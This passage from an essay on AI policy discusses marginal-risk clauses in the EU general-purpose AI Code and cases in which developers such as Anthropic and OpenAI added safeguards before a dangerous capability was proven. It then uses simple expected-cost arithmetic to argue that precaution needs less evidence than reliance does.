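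Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also have pressed the American government to regulate. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

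The AI Office discussed these clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, they cover situations in which a developer might change its safety approach because competitors are deploying more capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office told the signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, in the German trade magazine Digital Magazin, reports that a developer would have to document which rival model it was using as its reference and which checks it was still carrying out. It adds that the AI Office has not yet settled on a method for deciding whether the rival's model is less safe.

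The clauses have a sensible rationale. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with an attack, refusing the same help elsewhere protects few people and inconveniences legitimate users. A careful developer that keeps expensive safeguards may also lose customers to a careless one, leaving it with less money and influence to make the whole industry safer.

The Code accepts this reasoning in one narrow case. A developer doesn't have to follow its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. This exemption is easier to defend than a general marginal-risk clause, because anyone can test downloadable weights and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copied them.

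The first objection to the clauses is that the developer has to know that a rival's model can really do the dangerous task, but it can't inspect that model. For example, nobody had shown the small, cheap models in AISLE's experiments building a working attack. Someone could still have argued that Anthropic had no reason to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because those models could already find the same flaws. A clause that accepted such evidence would have removed safeguards because of a capability that attackers were not known to have.

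Even when the rival's model has the capability, releasing a second model with it may do more harm than the developer expects. The second model may be cheaper, easier to use or available in more countries. Its release also makes the first release harder to undo, because attackers can switch to the second model if the rival repairs its safeguards.

The harm from several releases can also add up. Suppose each unsafe model independently creates a 10% chance of a disaster. The first release adds 10 percentage points to the total risk, the second adds 9, and the fifth adds about 6.6. Every developer after the first can truthfully report that it is adding less risk than the first did, but by the fifth release the total chance has reached 41%. If the models were perfect substitutes, the later releases would add nothing, and the developers' argument would be sound. However, each developer has to decide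 which of these situations it is in while under commercial pressure.

Rules that accept evidence from another model seem justified when that model's weights are public and independent testers have used it to complete the whole dangerous task on a budget attackers could afford. A rival developer's announcement, a benchmark score or success at one stage of the task should not be enough.

### Safeguards before proof

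Developers sometimes add safeguards before anyone has shown that a model has a dangerous capability. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, meant to make the weights harder to steal and to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these measures but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule that out.

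One reason was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had considered a fivefold improvement clearly worrying, but the groups were small and it could not be sure that 2.5 was low enough. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved scores by a smaller factor of 1.7 and did not get the new protections. So Anthropic did not assume that a capability one model might have was also present in the other.

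OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards meant for a system that could. In February 2026 it took the same precaution against cyber attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview two months later was different, because Anthropic had already watched that model build working attacks.

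In these cases the developers relied mainly on tests of the model itself, which were inconclusive. Results from other models can also make a hidden capability more plausible. If two rival laboratories' models have just crossed a danger threshold, a third laboratory should take a borderline result on its own model more seriously than it would have a year earlier.

Precautions can burden users as well as the developer. In early tests, the kind of filter that Anthropic later used for ASL-3 refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed about 24% more computation. Such a filter may block biologists' harmless questions. When a company restricts access to a whole model, as with Mythos Preview, software makers without access lose a tool that could have helped them repair their products.

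### Why precaution needs less evidence than reliance

The same evidence can justify protecting people against a capability and still be too weak to justify depending on it. This follows from the costs of being wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that a target system has a certain capability. If safeguards cost $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ from misuse, they are worth having when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

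Someone who relies on the system gains $G$ if it has the capability and loses $K$ if it doesn't. Reliance is worthwhile only when

$$pG > (1-p)K, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{K}{G+K}.$$

Suppose a model from another laboratory has just shown that it can find serious flaws in software. In the scheduling example, the starting chance that the target could do the same after a success like this was 0.20. All the costs below are invented.

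The target's developer could add safeguards for €1 million, and misuse of an unprotected model that had the capability would cause €50 million of damage. The safeguards are worthwhile if $p$ is above 2%. At 20% the expected damage is €10 million, so the developer should add them.

A bank is considering replacing its security reviewers with the same model. It would save €1 million if the model could do their work and lose €4 million if it couldn't, so it should replace them only if $p$ is above 80%. At 20%, its expected loss would be €3 million. The developer and the bank can therefore agree about the evidence and still both be right to treat the model differently.

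Whether a failed test of the target justifies removing the safeguards depends on the test's power. If the target fails a test of power 0.6, the chance that it has the capability falls to about 0.09. The expected damage is still about €4.5 million, so the developer should keep the safeguards. If it fails a test of power 0.95 instead, the chance falls to about 0.012 and the expected damage to about €0.6 million. That is less than the safeguards cost, so the developer has a reason to remove them.

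Evidence from elsewhere could be enough for the bank if it came from a system much more like the bank's own. Another user's success with the same weights gave a starting chance of 0.90, at which the bank should expect to gain €0.5 million. But if the bank then ran even the weaker test and the model failed, the chance would fall to 0.78, just below what the bank needs.

The EU comparison test is also a form of reliance, because the developer relies on the new model *not* having a dangerous capability. Suppose an outside evaluation costs €500,000 and would prevent the same €50 million loss if the comparison was wrong. Skipping the evaluation makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 1%. This is a good reason for the Code to require a well-understood reference and a wide margin before a developer can skip outside evaluation, even though a report about a rival's model is enough to prompt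 further tests.

The asymmetry depends on the stakes, though. A student who wants to know whether a chatbot can explain a theorem loses only a few minutes if it can't, so even a small chance justifies trying. If safeguards cost €15 million instead of €1 million, they would not be worthwhile at 20%. A developer also can't decide by imagining an ever larger disaster, because a big enough $L$ would justify any restriction on any model, including one with almost no chance of having the capability. The developer needs a defensible estimate of $p$, and once it can run the target on the task, a strong test will usually improve that estimate more than another report about a different model.
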